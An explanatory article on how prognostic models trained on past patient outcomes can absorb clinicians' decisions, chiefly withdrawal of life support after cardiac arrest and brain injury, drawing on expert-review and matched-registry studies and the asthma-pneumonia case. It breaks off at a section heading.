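# How medical prediction models trained on past outcomes can entrench clinicians' present beliefs

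## How clinicians' beliefs enter outcome data

A prognostic model is a statistical or machine learning model that estimates a patient's chance of a future outcome, such as leaving hospital alive or waking from a coma. Researchers build these models from outcome data, which are records of what happened to past patients under the care they received. Those outcomes depend on both the care and the disease. Clinicians choose treatment partly according to how they expect a patient to fare, and a patient who looks hopeless usually gets less of it. If that patient then dies, the death is recorded, and a model built from such records can reproduce the clinicians' expectation as if it were a fact about the illness.

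Much of the research on this problem concerns patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) puts their number at over 150,000 hospital patients a year in the United States, of whom around 70% die before discharge. Many arrive in a coma. Waking can take several days, and early on doctors find it hard to tell who will wake. When families see no chance that the patient will wake, most choose to stop the treatment keeping the patient alive, which is called withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST). *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew treatment because the neurological outlook seemed poor, and 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

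### How developers train and check a model

A developer starts with a table that has one row per patient. Most columns hold predictors, such as age, how long the heart was stopped, and brain scan results. One column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, such as "recovered" or "died". A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, and the developer then tests the model on patients not used in training. Both steps take the label as given. A death from an irreparably damaged brain and a death after an early withdrawal of treatment are both recorded as "died", so the algorithm handles them identically.

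Prediction models are tested mainly on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten of the patients given a 10% chance should have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would make its predictions too low but leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. After cardiac arrest that would be a serious fault because, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual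 Outcomes*, small differences near a very low chance of recovery can influence whether treatment continues.

Both measures compare predictions with recorded labels. Neither tests the labels.

### Reification and self-fulfilling prophecy

Reification here means treating a statistic that depends on clinicians' beliefs and choices as a fixed fact about the patient or disease. For example, "Patients with this finding have a 4% chance of recovery" is a reified claim if the figure would be 12% at a hospital that withdrew treatment less readily.

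A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that makes its own outcome more likely by changing what people do. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term in 1948 for a false belief that provokes the behaviour that makes it true. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) drop the requirement that the belief be false. They call a prediction self-fulfilling when someone finds it credible enough to act on and that action brings about the predicted outcome, even if the same outcome would otherwise have happened some other way.

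*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, a 62-year-old man who remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his physician and family decide to let him die. The prognosis was self-fulfilling. It may also have been correct, and the decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can find that out from Hans's death.

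Reification and self-fulfilling prophecy often occur together and are easy to confuse, but only self-fulfilling prophecy requires someone to act on a prediction. King and Mertens call a prediction that nobody acts on "inert". A model that no hospital has switched on therefore cannot be a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it can still reflect doctors' beliefs, because decisions they made years earlier shaped the labels it was trained on. Running a new model silently, with its output hidden from staff, prevents it from influencing care but does not remove those beliefs from the model.

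Doctors can also act on a self-fulfilling prognosis without mistaking anything for a law of nature, as when they withdraw life support knowing that the withdrawal will cause the death. King and Mertens treat a case like this as an exception to what they call a "process mistake", which is treating something as unaffected by one's own activity when it is affected. Reifying a number is much the same kind of mistake.

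### One hundred patients

In a hypothetical example, 100 comatose patients all show the same feared sign on examination. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80, and all 80 die. The other 20 get full treatment, and 4 recover. A doctor with a new patient who has the sign wants to know the chance of recovery if treatment continues.

If every death counts as a true label, the answer is 4%. Elmer and colleagues note that most research has taken this approach, and that it requires clinical decisions and prognostic tests to be perfectly accurate.

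Leaving out the 80 patients whose treatment stopped gives 4 in 20, or 20%. That figure applies to the whole group only if the 20 resemble it, which is doubtful, since doctors chose whom to keep treating by examining the patients. Elmer and colleagues also object that a figure holding only for patients whose treatment continues is hard to use in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether a new patient will be one of them.

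The missing quantity is a set of counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to patients under the decision that their doctors did not take. Write q for the share of the 80 who would have recovered with continued treatment. Recovery in the whole group would then have been

(4 + 80q) / 100.

Counting every death as a true label assumes that q, the share of the 80 who would have lived, is 0. Leaving out the 80 amounts to assuming that q is 0.2, so that 16 of them would have lived. The records are consistent with any q from 0 to 1, so the survival rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. That range would be the same with 100,000 patients treated in the same way.

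The top of that range is implausible. Elmer and colleagues consider it too extreme to assume recovery even for all the patients whose treatment is withdrawn very early. Doctors may stop treating the sicker patients, which would put q below 0.2 and the answer somewhere between 4% and 20%. But assuming this means trusting the doctors' judgement, which the exercise was meant to check. Schoeffer and colleagues call this general problem label indeterminacy, meaning that some labels cannot be known and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in.

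The recovery rate also depends on the treatment policy, the rule or habit by which doctors give or deny a treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from 40 of the same 100 patients instead of 80, and one in five of the other 60 recovers, there are 12 recoveries. The recovery rate for patients with the sign rises from 4% to 12%, although the condition of their brains is the same. If doctors withdraw treatment from all 100, the rate is 0%.

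The usual tests would not detect any of this. A model that gives 4% to patients with the sign will be perfectly calibrated on the next 100 if doctors keep withdrawing treatment from 80 of them with the same results. Its AUC may also be high, because the sign is associated with death in the records.

### Three routes into the data

In the example, withdrawing treatment both causes the patient's death and hides whether they could have recovered. In other settings, one effect can occur without the other, and beliefs can also enter the data without any treatment decision.

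Even an accurately recorded outcome depends on the clinician's treatment decision as well as the patient's condition. This can make a model's predictions too optimistic or too pessimistic. Many hospitals use early warning systems, which alert staff when a patient seems to be deteriorating. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) argue from data at King's College Hospital in London that machine learning models often fail to account for the effect of these systems on outcomes. A patient whose alarming readings prompted quick, life-saving treatment is recorded as a survivor, and a model trained on many such patients can score the same readings as fairly harmless.

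Statisticians speak of selective labels when an earlier human decision determines whose outcome can be observed. The standard example is a bank loan, since nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Shen and colleagues give a medical parallel in triage, where staff decide who gets a diagnostic workup and the result of the workup would have served as the label. Sending a patient home without a test for a heart attack does not cause one, but it leaves the label missing, which a developer can at least see. Withdrawal of life support is harder to spot because the record contains a valid entry, "died", although the developer wanted to know whether the patient would have died with continued treatment.

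A clinician's judgement can be the label a model learns to predict, or one of its inputs. Some outcomes exist in the data only as opinions. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of pneumonia, which experts diagnose so inconsistently that a model may have no ground truth to learn from. Shen and colleagues deliberately used opinions to train a model. For each patient whose recovery nobody could observe, they collected three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery under continued treatment. They trained the model partly on these estimates, which they described as imperfect signals of expert belief, not true outcomes.

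Clinicians' judgement can also enter through the predictors. *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?*, an essay on the statistician Frank Harrell's website, praises a simple mortality model for leaving out treatments and procedures that could create "a kind of circularity with death". An order for comfort care, for instance, would predict death very well, because the doctor who wrote it expected the patient to die and had stopped trying to prevent it.

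### How machine learning can carry a prophecy forward

*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) identifies four ways models might spread clinicians' beliefs.

A model encodes clinicians' past beliefs when it takes no account of treatment decisions. De-Arteaga and Elmer consider this common because many of the clinical actions that influence an outcome are never recorded in the data. A chart usually shows that a ventilator was stopped, but it may not show that a doctor decided against starting a treatment. In the cardiac arrest cohort, Elmer and colleagues classed deaths from multi-organ failure as uncertain outcomes because a doctor may have decided not to offer dialysis or mechanical circulatory support without recording the decision, in which case ordinary training data would show only that the patient's organs failed.

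Physicians and AI systems can reinforce each other's errors. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided whether to treat a series of patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified by their sensitivity to a treatment. The treatment was equally effective for all patients in one experiment and ineffective for all patients in the other. In both, the physicians gave it more often to patients classified as highly sensitive and rated it as more effective for them, although the recoveries they saw during the session contradicted the classification. The experiments did not include retraining a model on the results. Where the treatment works, however, retraining could reinforce the error, because more of the patients classified as highly sensitive get treated and recover, and a new model trained on those recoveries would tend to confirm the old classification.

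A model can also make a mistake that no clinician had made before, and later outcomes can appear to confirm it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital does not offer ECMO when predicted survival is below 10%. Over the next five years, patients like this one go without ECMO and die, and when developers retrain the model on those years, its prediction falls to 0%. If the true survival rate with ECMO had been 15%, the deaths would still have seemed consistent with the original prediction. In this retraining loop, the model changes care, which changes the outcomes used to train the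 next model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) formally studies when an accurate model does harm in this way.

**A correct policy can become outdated as medicine improves.** In an editorial in *Neonatal Intensive Care* on infants born at 24 weeks of pregnancy or earlier, Shah (2017) notes that their survival has risen with advances in care. A unit might have stopped offering intensive care at 23 weeks when no baby born that early survived even with it. Twenty years later, the equipment and drugs would be better, but the unit's records would still contain no survivors at 23 weeks because nobody there had tried intensive care again. A model trained on those records would put the chance of survival at zero. Shah also points out that reported rates depend on the denominator and on each institution's and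 region's philosophy of care. A survival rate per baby born can differ from a rate per baby treated, as the 4% and the 20% do.

### Early warnings, 2018 and 2019

Specialists in intensive care knew about the problem well before hospitals took an interest in machine learning, and the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson published an analysis of it in 2009. About a decade later, *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care* (Char, Shah and Magnus, 2018), a short commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, brought the warning to a wider medical readership. It observed that if clinicians always withdraw care from patients with certain findings, such as extreme prematurity or a brain injury, a machine learning system may classify those findings as always fatal. This corresponds to the 100-patient example with treatment withdrawn from all 100 patients.

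Char and colleagues also worried that the pooled data, the "electronic collective memory", might acquire an authority that nobody had intended. As hospitals move to shift work, fewer clinicians follow an illness from beginning to end, so fewer can compare the pooled data with their own experience. But Char and colleagues acknowledged that well-designed algorithms could compensate for known biases or identify areas that need research.

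A year later Challen and colleagues listed two related dangers among the medium-term safety issues for medical AI. The first was that a model can reinforce outmoded practice. When regulators withdraw a drug, a programmer can rewrite a rule-based system the same day, but a model that learns from data has no records of the new practice to learn from. The second was the self-fulfilling prediction. In their example, a model predicts a poor prognosis for cancer patients, who then get palliative instead of curative treatment, and their deaths strengthen the pattern. Frequent updates help keep old habits from persisting in a model, but they risk training it on the effects of its own predictions.

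The arguments in both papers rely on hypothetical cases, and neither paper includes an estimate of q, the share of patients who would have recovered if their doctors had continued treatment.

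## How far treatment decisions shape recorded outcomes: expert review and comparisons between countries

Hospital records don't contain q, the share of patients who would have recovered with continued treatment. Researchers have tried to estimate it for real cardiac arrest patients by asking experts to review the cases and by following similar patients in countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. Both methods examine the outcome data before anyone trains a model on them.

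The problem is acute after cardiac arrest because doctors may withdraw treatment before a patient has had time to wake. The brain goes without oxygen while the heart is stopped, and sedatives given afterwards can hide the extent of the damage. At the Pittsburgh centre that Elmer and colleagues studied, patients who recovered woke a median of 47 hours after the arrest, and a quarter of them took 91 hours or more. When doctors withdrew treatment because of the neurological outlook, they did so at a median of 76 hours. In a quarter of these cases they did so within 37 hours, when most of the patients who would eventually wake were still unconscious.

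Doctors can also limit treatment in less visible ways than withdrawing it. *Burying our mistakes*, a paper on prognosis after severe brain injury, cites several studies in which decisions to limit treatment were closely associated with the physician's prediction that the patient was unlikely to survive, for example with a chance below 10%. Patients expected to have a poor outcome may also go without ventilation, pressure monitoring inside the skull or neurosurgery.

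### Asking experts about patients who died

Elmer and colleagues first sorted 2,391 patients by whether the record showed a clear outcome. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome: 246 met the criteria for brain death and 94 left hospital still unresponsive. The researchers classed the outcomes of the remaining 1,431 (59.8%) as uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them for neurological reasons, and the other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The paper's abstract describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal, but 39% had a different recorded cause, and the researchers only suspected that someone might have limited those patients' treatment before they died.

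The study recruited 38 specialists from several countries. Each had at least two of three qualifications: having cared for more than 150 patients after cardiac arrest, recent publications on the subject, and a leading role in a large trial. They met by video in groups of three or four, reviewed a structured summary of each case and the original brain scans and EEG recordings, and could ask for more details from the chart. Each then separately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and surviving to discharge if treatment had continued. They used a seven-point scale: zero, up to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 25%, 25 to 50%, and over 50%. The reviews took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates, about three per patient.

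| Chance of recovery with continued treatment | At least one expert gave this or more | All experts gave this or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The study's headline result, 63.8%, is the share of patients for whom at least one of about three experts estimated a 1% or greater chance of recovery. It is easy to misread as the share who would have lived. The median estimate was below 1%, and in 518 cases (36.2%) every expert put the chance below 1%. Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because clinicians in their earlier research had considered it relevant to decisions. That is a reason to care about patients above the threshold, but not a sign that many of them would have recovered.

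A figure that depends on the most hopeful expert also rises when experts disagree more. Suppose three experts each answer "1% or more" in 30% of cases at random. At least one of them will give that answer in 66% of cases, close to the study's actual figure, but all three will give it in fewer than 3%. In the study, all three gave it in 15.9% of cases, so they were responding to something in the cases. But they still differed a great deal, with the highest and lowest estimates at least three steps apart on the scale in 271 cases. A gap of that size could mean "no chance" from one expert and "5 to 10%" from another.

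The study tested the experts by having them review 34 cases again at least a year later, and by including 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome hidden. On the repeated cases, the typical difference between an expert's two answers was zero steps. For the patients who had recovered, the median estimate was over 50%, and the most pessimistic was 25 to 50%. The experts could therefore use information up to hospital discharge to recognise a patient who was recovering, but these tests don't establish whether 2% of the patients given a 2% chance would have recovered. To check that, researchers would need to keep treating several hundred such patients and count the survivors.

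The estimates may also be too low. The experts knew that the patients in the uncertain cases had died, and they had trained in a field where withdrawing life support routinely prevents anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Experts from the treating hospital gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they shared the hospital's habits or because outsiders were less sure how its patients usually fared.

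Even so, expert review narrows the range considerably. Without it, the share of the whole cohort with a good outcome could be anywhere from 26%, if every uncertain patient was bound to die, to 86%, if all of them would have recovered. A generous estimate of q from the table is 11%, or about 154 of the 1,431 patients. This assumes that the most hopeful expert was right about every patient, that each patient's chance of recovery was at the top of the band, and that the 203 patients in the highest group had an even chance. The median estimate suggests a much lower number.

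### Countries where doctors seldom withdraw treatment

The other approach replaces opinion with patients whose treatment continued. It depends on the guidelines that doctors use to judge prognosis after cardiac arrest.

The European Resuscitation Council and the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine publish joint guidelines. Their 2021 version tells doctors to wait at least 72 hours after the arrest before assessing the neurological outlook. If the patient is still in a deep coma, they look for six unfavourable signs:

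- no pupil or corneal reflexes in either eye
- no response in the brain's cortex, on either side, to electrical stimulation of a nerve at the wrist
- a severely abnormal EEG
- a high blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- continuous muscle jerks, called status myoclonus, in the first 72 hours
- extensive damage on a brain scan

Two or more signs indicate that a poor outcome is likely. With one or none, the prognosis is indeterminate, and the guidelines advise doctors to keep observing the patient and reassess.

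*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied these criteria retrospectively to patients from four earlier studies. Two were large international trials of temperature control, TTM and TTM2, which allowed withdrawal. The others were a Korean and an Italian registry where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment. The researchers selected 497 trial patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest, at a median of 143 hours. A good outcome meant being independent in basic daily activities at six months.

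The Korean setting suits this comparison because hospital policy, rather than the patient's prognosis, decides whether treatment continues. *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome*, a study of patients treated in Seoul in 2024 and 2025, explains that Korean law has permitted withdrawal of treatment since 2018 but that the hospital allows it only for organ donation. Patients there whom a European doctor would consider hopeless usually stay on treatment, and the registry records their outcomes.

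To find comparable patients, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated each patient's propensity score, here the chance that doctors would withdraw treatment from a patient with those characteristics. The score for the Korean comparison used 11 variables, including age, how long the heart was stopped, and whether anyone saw the collapse. The researchers then paired each patient from the trials with a registry patient who had nearly the same score and exactly the same number of unfavourable signs.

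No patient with two or more signs recovered well, whether or not treatment was withdrawn. This was true of all 303 such patients in the trials and all 413 in the two registries, including those without a match. When an event fails to occur in n patients, a common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on its true rate at about 3/n, which is 0.7% for the registry patients. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports a similar result from a German hospital, where doctors continued treatment in some patients despite poor findings, followed them long term, and saw no unexpected late recovery.

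But continued treatment did change what the registries recorded. All the matched trial patients with two or more signs died, while 15% of their Korean and 25% of their Italian counterparts survived with severe disability. A model trained to predict death would therefore learn a different risk for the same signs in Seoul and in Europe. If developers counted death and severe disability together as a "poor outcome", the risk would be 100% in both places. How much a treatment policy affects the labels can therefore depend on how developers group outcomes.

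Among all matched patients, only 1 of 298 trial patients (0.3%) recovered well, compared with 55 of their 298 Korean controls (18%). In the Italian comparison, none of the 166 trial patients recovered well, compared with 43 of 166 controls (26%). The paper's abstract presents these as results for patients with an indeterminate prognosis, but the figures in its results table cover every matched patient, including the roughly half who had two or more signs. None of those patients recovered well, so leaving them out raises the rates to 55 of 148 Korean controls (37%) and 43 of 94 Italian controls (46%). The apparent loss among patients with an indeterminate prognosis is therefore about twice as large as the abstract suggests.

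More patients also survived with severe disability when treatment continued. The share was 14% among the matched Korean patients and 22% among the Italian patients, compared with about 1% in the trials. For every four controls who regained independence, roughly three others survived with severe disability.

### Could other differences explain the gap?

A gap this large makes it important to check the matching. The cohorts were quite different before matching. Doctors attributed 91% of the arrests in the trials to a heart problem, but only 65% of those in the registries. Matching removed most of the recorded differences but left out many patients, because the researchers found a Korean match for only 60% of the trial patients and an Italian match for only 33%.

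A harder problem is that doctors at the bedside see things that no registry variable captures, such as a patient who has shown no response at all for five days. If doctors withdrew treatment partly for such reasons, the patients they withdrew it from were sicker than controls with the same score. The results are consistent with this concern. Among Korean controls whose score put the chance of withdrawal at 40% or less, 39 of 140 (28%) recovered well, compared with 3 of 73 (4%) among those with a score above 60%. The apparent loss of good recoveries is therefore greatest among patients whose recorded characteristics gave doctors little reason to stop treatment. Doctors who stopped treating these patients were either badly wrong or had reasons that the data do not contain.

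Time in coma is probably the most important missing variable. A patient whose doctors withdrew treatment at hour 143 had almost certainly not woken by then. The 11 variables do not include whether the matched control was still unconscious at the same hour, so the control may have woken on day four. In Pittsburgh, three-quarters of the patients who recovered had woken by hour 91. Patients still in a coma on day six have a worse prognosis, so a comparison that ignores time in coma will overstate the harm of withdrawing treatment.

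Differences in testing could bias the result in either direction. The matched trial patients had a median of four of the six signs checked, while the Korean controls had two. A control with one bad sign out of two tests may have had others that nobody looked for, which would make the controls sicker than they appear and the true gap larger. But doctors stop testing patients who wake up, so some controls may have had fewer tests because they were doing well.

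Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who do not withdraw treatment may still treat patients less intensively when they expect them to do badly. If so, some of the controls who died could have lived, and the study understates the loss.

Another comparison in the same paper matched all eligible trial patients, whether or not doctors withdrew treatment, with registry patients, which avoids selecting patients by what their doctors decided. The rates of good outcome were practically the same, at 31 to 32%. This doesn't contradict the 18 to 26%, because the expected difference is small. Lagebrant and colleagues reweighted the registry outcomes to fit the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, and estimated that 85 to 88 of them (17 to 18%) would otherwise have recovered well. Across the 2,768 eligible trial patients, that is about 3 percentage points, perhaps somewhat more in the sicker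 subset that could be matched. Slightly better care in the trials could hide a loss of that size, though the similar rates don't support the estimate of harm either. Survival with severe disability did differ clearly, at 4% in the trials and 10 to 12% in the registries.

Lagebrant and colleagues varied the score and the matching method and got similar results. This guards against results that depend on the choice of method, but every version used the same recorded variables. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out unidentified confounders, meaning unrecorded differences that affect both the decision and the outcome.

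An earlier study, *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common* (2019), reported that everyone in the early withdrawal group died, while 21% of the matched patients had a good outcome. It estimated that 19% of the withdrawal group would have had a good outcome with continued treatment, which is similar to the later study's figure. Both studies relied on matching, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

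### Why the two estimates differ

The experts' answers imply a much lower recovery rate than the 17 to 18% estimate, even though their figure of 63.8% is higher. The 63.8% is the share of patients they gave any chance of recovery above a low threshold, while the 17 to 18% is an estimate of how many would have recovered. Converted to an expected recovery rate, the experts' answers give 11% on very generous assumptions and probably far less. Elmer and colleagues also used the easier definition of success, which included patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others, whereas Lagebrant and colleagues required independence at six months.

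Part of the difference comes from which patients each study included. The expert review included 564 deaths from organ failure or another arrest, at a median of 15 hours, and some of those patients could not have been saved whatever the state of their brains. The experts gave lower estimates for deaths before 72 hours than for later ones. Lagebrant and colleagues excluded both early withdrawals and organ failure. If all 154 recoveries in the generous calculation were among the 867 patients with a neurological withdrawal, the share would be 18%, the same as the matched estimate, but that figure relies on accepting the most hopeful expert's estimate for every patient.

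The rest probably reflects errors in opposite directions. Experts who have rarely seen such patients treated without withdrawal may underestimate their chances, and including controls who had already woken makes withdrawal look more harmful than it was. The true q for these patients may well lie between the two estimates, though neither study can prove it.

The two studies agree on more than one would expect from their headline figures. Both identify a large group with almost no chance of a good recovery: the 36.2% for whom every expert put the chance below 1%, and the 62% of trial patients with two or more unfavourable signs. Both also leave another large group for whom the recorded death is weak evidence of what continued treatment would have done. Lagebrant and colleagues obscure this agreement by misreporting the expert review. They write that the panel agreed on a chance above 1% in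 one-third of cases, but the experts agreed on 1% or more in 15.9%. About a third is the share of cases in which they all put the chance below 1%.

Counting every death as a true label therefore introduces little error for patients with several strong signs of brain damage, but could introduce a lot for patients with one sign or none. Shen and colleagues tried to correct such doubtful labels by training a model partly on expert estimates.

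### Severe brain injury

Many deaths after traumatic brain injury also follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a review, cites a multicentre study in which 70% of patients who died after severe injury had treatment withdrawn, with a range of 45% to 87%. Differences between patients may explain some of that range, but where a patient is treated also matters. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy*, describes models trained on data from 155,639 American trauma patients to predict who would have treatment withdrawn. The hospital's withdrawal rate was among the three most important predictors, along with age and a score for level of consciousness. Half of the withdrawals took place within 46.4 hours of the start of care.

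That finding shows that local habit shapes the decision. To learn how the decision affects outcomes, researchers need to know how similar patients fare when treatment continues. *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes a study that used data on 1,392 patients at 18 American trauma centres to estimate each patient's likelihood of having life support withdrawn. Of 90 patients who died after withdrawal, the investigators could match 80 with patients who had a similar estimated likelihood but stayed on treatment. They had six-month results for 56 of the matched patients who stayed on treatment, 31 of whom had died. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence.

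If 30% of the 25 survivors at six months became partly independent, that is about 8 people, or only one in seven of the 56 whom the investigators followed. The patients most likely to have treatment withdrawn did worse. Some of their matches reached partial independence, but only at 12 months.

This study also lacks the main strength of the Korean comparison. Its controls came from hospitals where withdrawal was possible, and someone had decided against it for each of them. Some families may have refused withdrawal for religious reasons, which have little to do with prognosis. In other cases, doctors may have seen a hopeful sign that the data do not include, and the controls' recoveries would then overstate how well the patients who died would have done if treatment had continued.

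A later study from Pittsburgh followed more than 500 patients for up to two years. UPMC (2026), the hospital system involved, announced that more than one in three critically ill patients could have achieved partial independence if their care had not been withdrawn. The detailed result in the announcement covers only patients who were fully dependent at three months, more than a third of whom could spend at least eight hours a day on their own by 24 months. That group excludes everyone who died in the first three months, so the figure cannot be applied to all patients whose treatment is withdrawn in the first week.

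In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), Shawn Eagle, the study's lead author, says that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, while doctors often withdraw treatment within three days. More than one in ten survivors in the study improved between 12 and 24 months after the injury. A label recorded at six months would miss those late gains even if doctors never withdrew treatment.

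### When withdrawal affects a clinical trial

Researchers usually use randomised trials to deal with hidden differences between patients, but withdrawing life-sustaining treatment can distort trial results too. Santos-Miranda, Glassl and colleagues (2026), in *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article*, discuss a 2025 reanalysis by Callaway and colleagues of the ALPS trial. ALPS compared two heart rhythm drugs, amiodarone and lidocaine, with a placebo in patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. Neither drug significantly improved survival.

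Callaway and colleagues found that doctors had withdrawn treatment from 14% of patients given amiodarone and 14.5% of those given lidocaine, but from only 10.8% of those given the placebo. Among patients who reached hospital, nearly 94% of those whose treatment was withdrawn died, compared with 28% of the others. Withdrawal may have been more common in the drug groups because the drugs got more patients to hospital alive, where their families then had to decide whether to continue treatment. When Callaway and colleagues tried different assumptions about what would have happened without withdrawal, the estimated benefits grew, especially for amiodarone. These estimates depend on outcomes that nobody saw, so they do not prove that the drug works. They do show that a finding of "no significant benefit" can depend partly on the assumption that every patient whose treatment was withdrawn would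 have died anyway.

Equal rates of withdrawal can also make a treatment's benefit look smaller. For example, a treatment might raise the share of good outcomes from 30% to 40%. If doctors in both groups mistakenly withdraw care from one in five of the patients who would have recovered, the recorded shares will be 24% and 32%, and the measured benefit will be 8 percentage points instead of 10. *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes* (2026) simulated trials in acute brain injury to study how such mistakes bias the measured effect.

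Statistical correction works only under the right assumption about why doctors withdrew treatment. *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment in the Analysis* tested three methods on simulated brain injury patients, whose true outcomes were known. Counting every withdrawal as a poor outcome gave accurate results when doctors withdrew treatment only from patients who would have done badly anyway. Leaving those patients out worked when withdrawal was random. The third method, inverse probability weighting, gives extra weight to patients who stayed on treatment although they resembled those whose treatment was withdrawn. A patient who had an 80% chance of withdrawal but stayed on treatment counts as five patients, to represent four similar patients whose treatment was withdrawn. This method worked when recorded characteristics such as age and severity explained the decisions. When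 doctors acted on something unrecorded that also affected recovery, all three methods gave biased results.

Randomly assigning patients to have treatment withdrawn would remove the influence of doctors' unrecorded reasons, but Lagebrant and colleagues note that such a trial would raise greater ethical concerns than matching does. Researchers can more easily control when doctors decide. In *TEMP-CARE*, a current trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, the protocol forbids doctors from withdrawing treatment because of a presumed poor outcome until a specialist has assessed the patient, at 72 hours or later. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* states that the specialist does not know which trial treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. The protocol allows exceptions for patients with a prior directive, an advanced illness or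 irreversible organ failure. Under these rules, a guess made on the first day should seldom lead to a recorded death, but nobody will know how patients whose treatment is withdrawn after the assessment would otherwise have fared.

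## What trained models have learned: physiology or clinicians' behaviour

If treatment decisions affect recorded outcomes, a model trained on those outcomes should show traces of those decisions. Researchers have looked for these traces in models simple enough to interpret, and have trained other models on little more than a list of what clinicians ordered.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known case, an American project in the mid-1990s compared machine learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. Cooper and colleagues published an evaluation in 1997, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives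 each predictor a single weight. But another system, which produced readable rules, had generated a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other patients with pneumonia, because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. They may also have reached care sooner than other patients, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the case.

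Suppose a hospital gives its asthmatic patients intensive care and 8% of them die, whereas 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records estimates their risk of death at 8%. If the hospital then sends home everyone with an estimated risk below 10%, the asthmatic patients lose the treatment that made their risk low, and 20% of them die.

The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, for example by retraining it without that predictor. They rejected the network because nobody could see what else it had learned. For instance, it might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors had treated them aggressively. Logistic regression had learned the same false link between asthma and lower risk, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

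Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 predictors, and fitted a generalised additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate risk curve for each predictor, so a doctor can check whether each curve makes sense. Theirs also included a few curves for pairs of predictors. It was at least as accurate as the less readable methods they tried, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again seemed to protect patients, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but could not confirm this from the model because none of the 46 predictors describes treatment.

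The asthma error makes patients look safer than they would be without their usual treatment, so clinicians who act on it could send home a patient who needs intensive care. Withdrawing life support makes patients look less likely to survive than they would be if treatment continued, and a model that learns from those deaths could lead clinicians to stop treating someone who would have recovered.

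The same model may contain an example of the pessimistic kind. Its risk curve for age jumps at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether doctors, consciously or not, treat patients over 85 differently. They also thought the jump might be an artefact, because the estimates are less certain at that age.

Doctors who find a suspicious curve can delete or redraw it. Neither change shows how asthmatic patients would fare at home, so an expert has to supply that figure. Retraining without the asthma column may not remove the problem either, because related predictors such as wheezing can reproduce part of the same pattern.

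### Risk curves that bend where treatment starts

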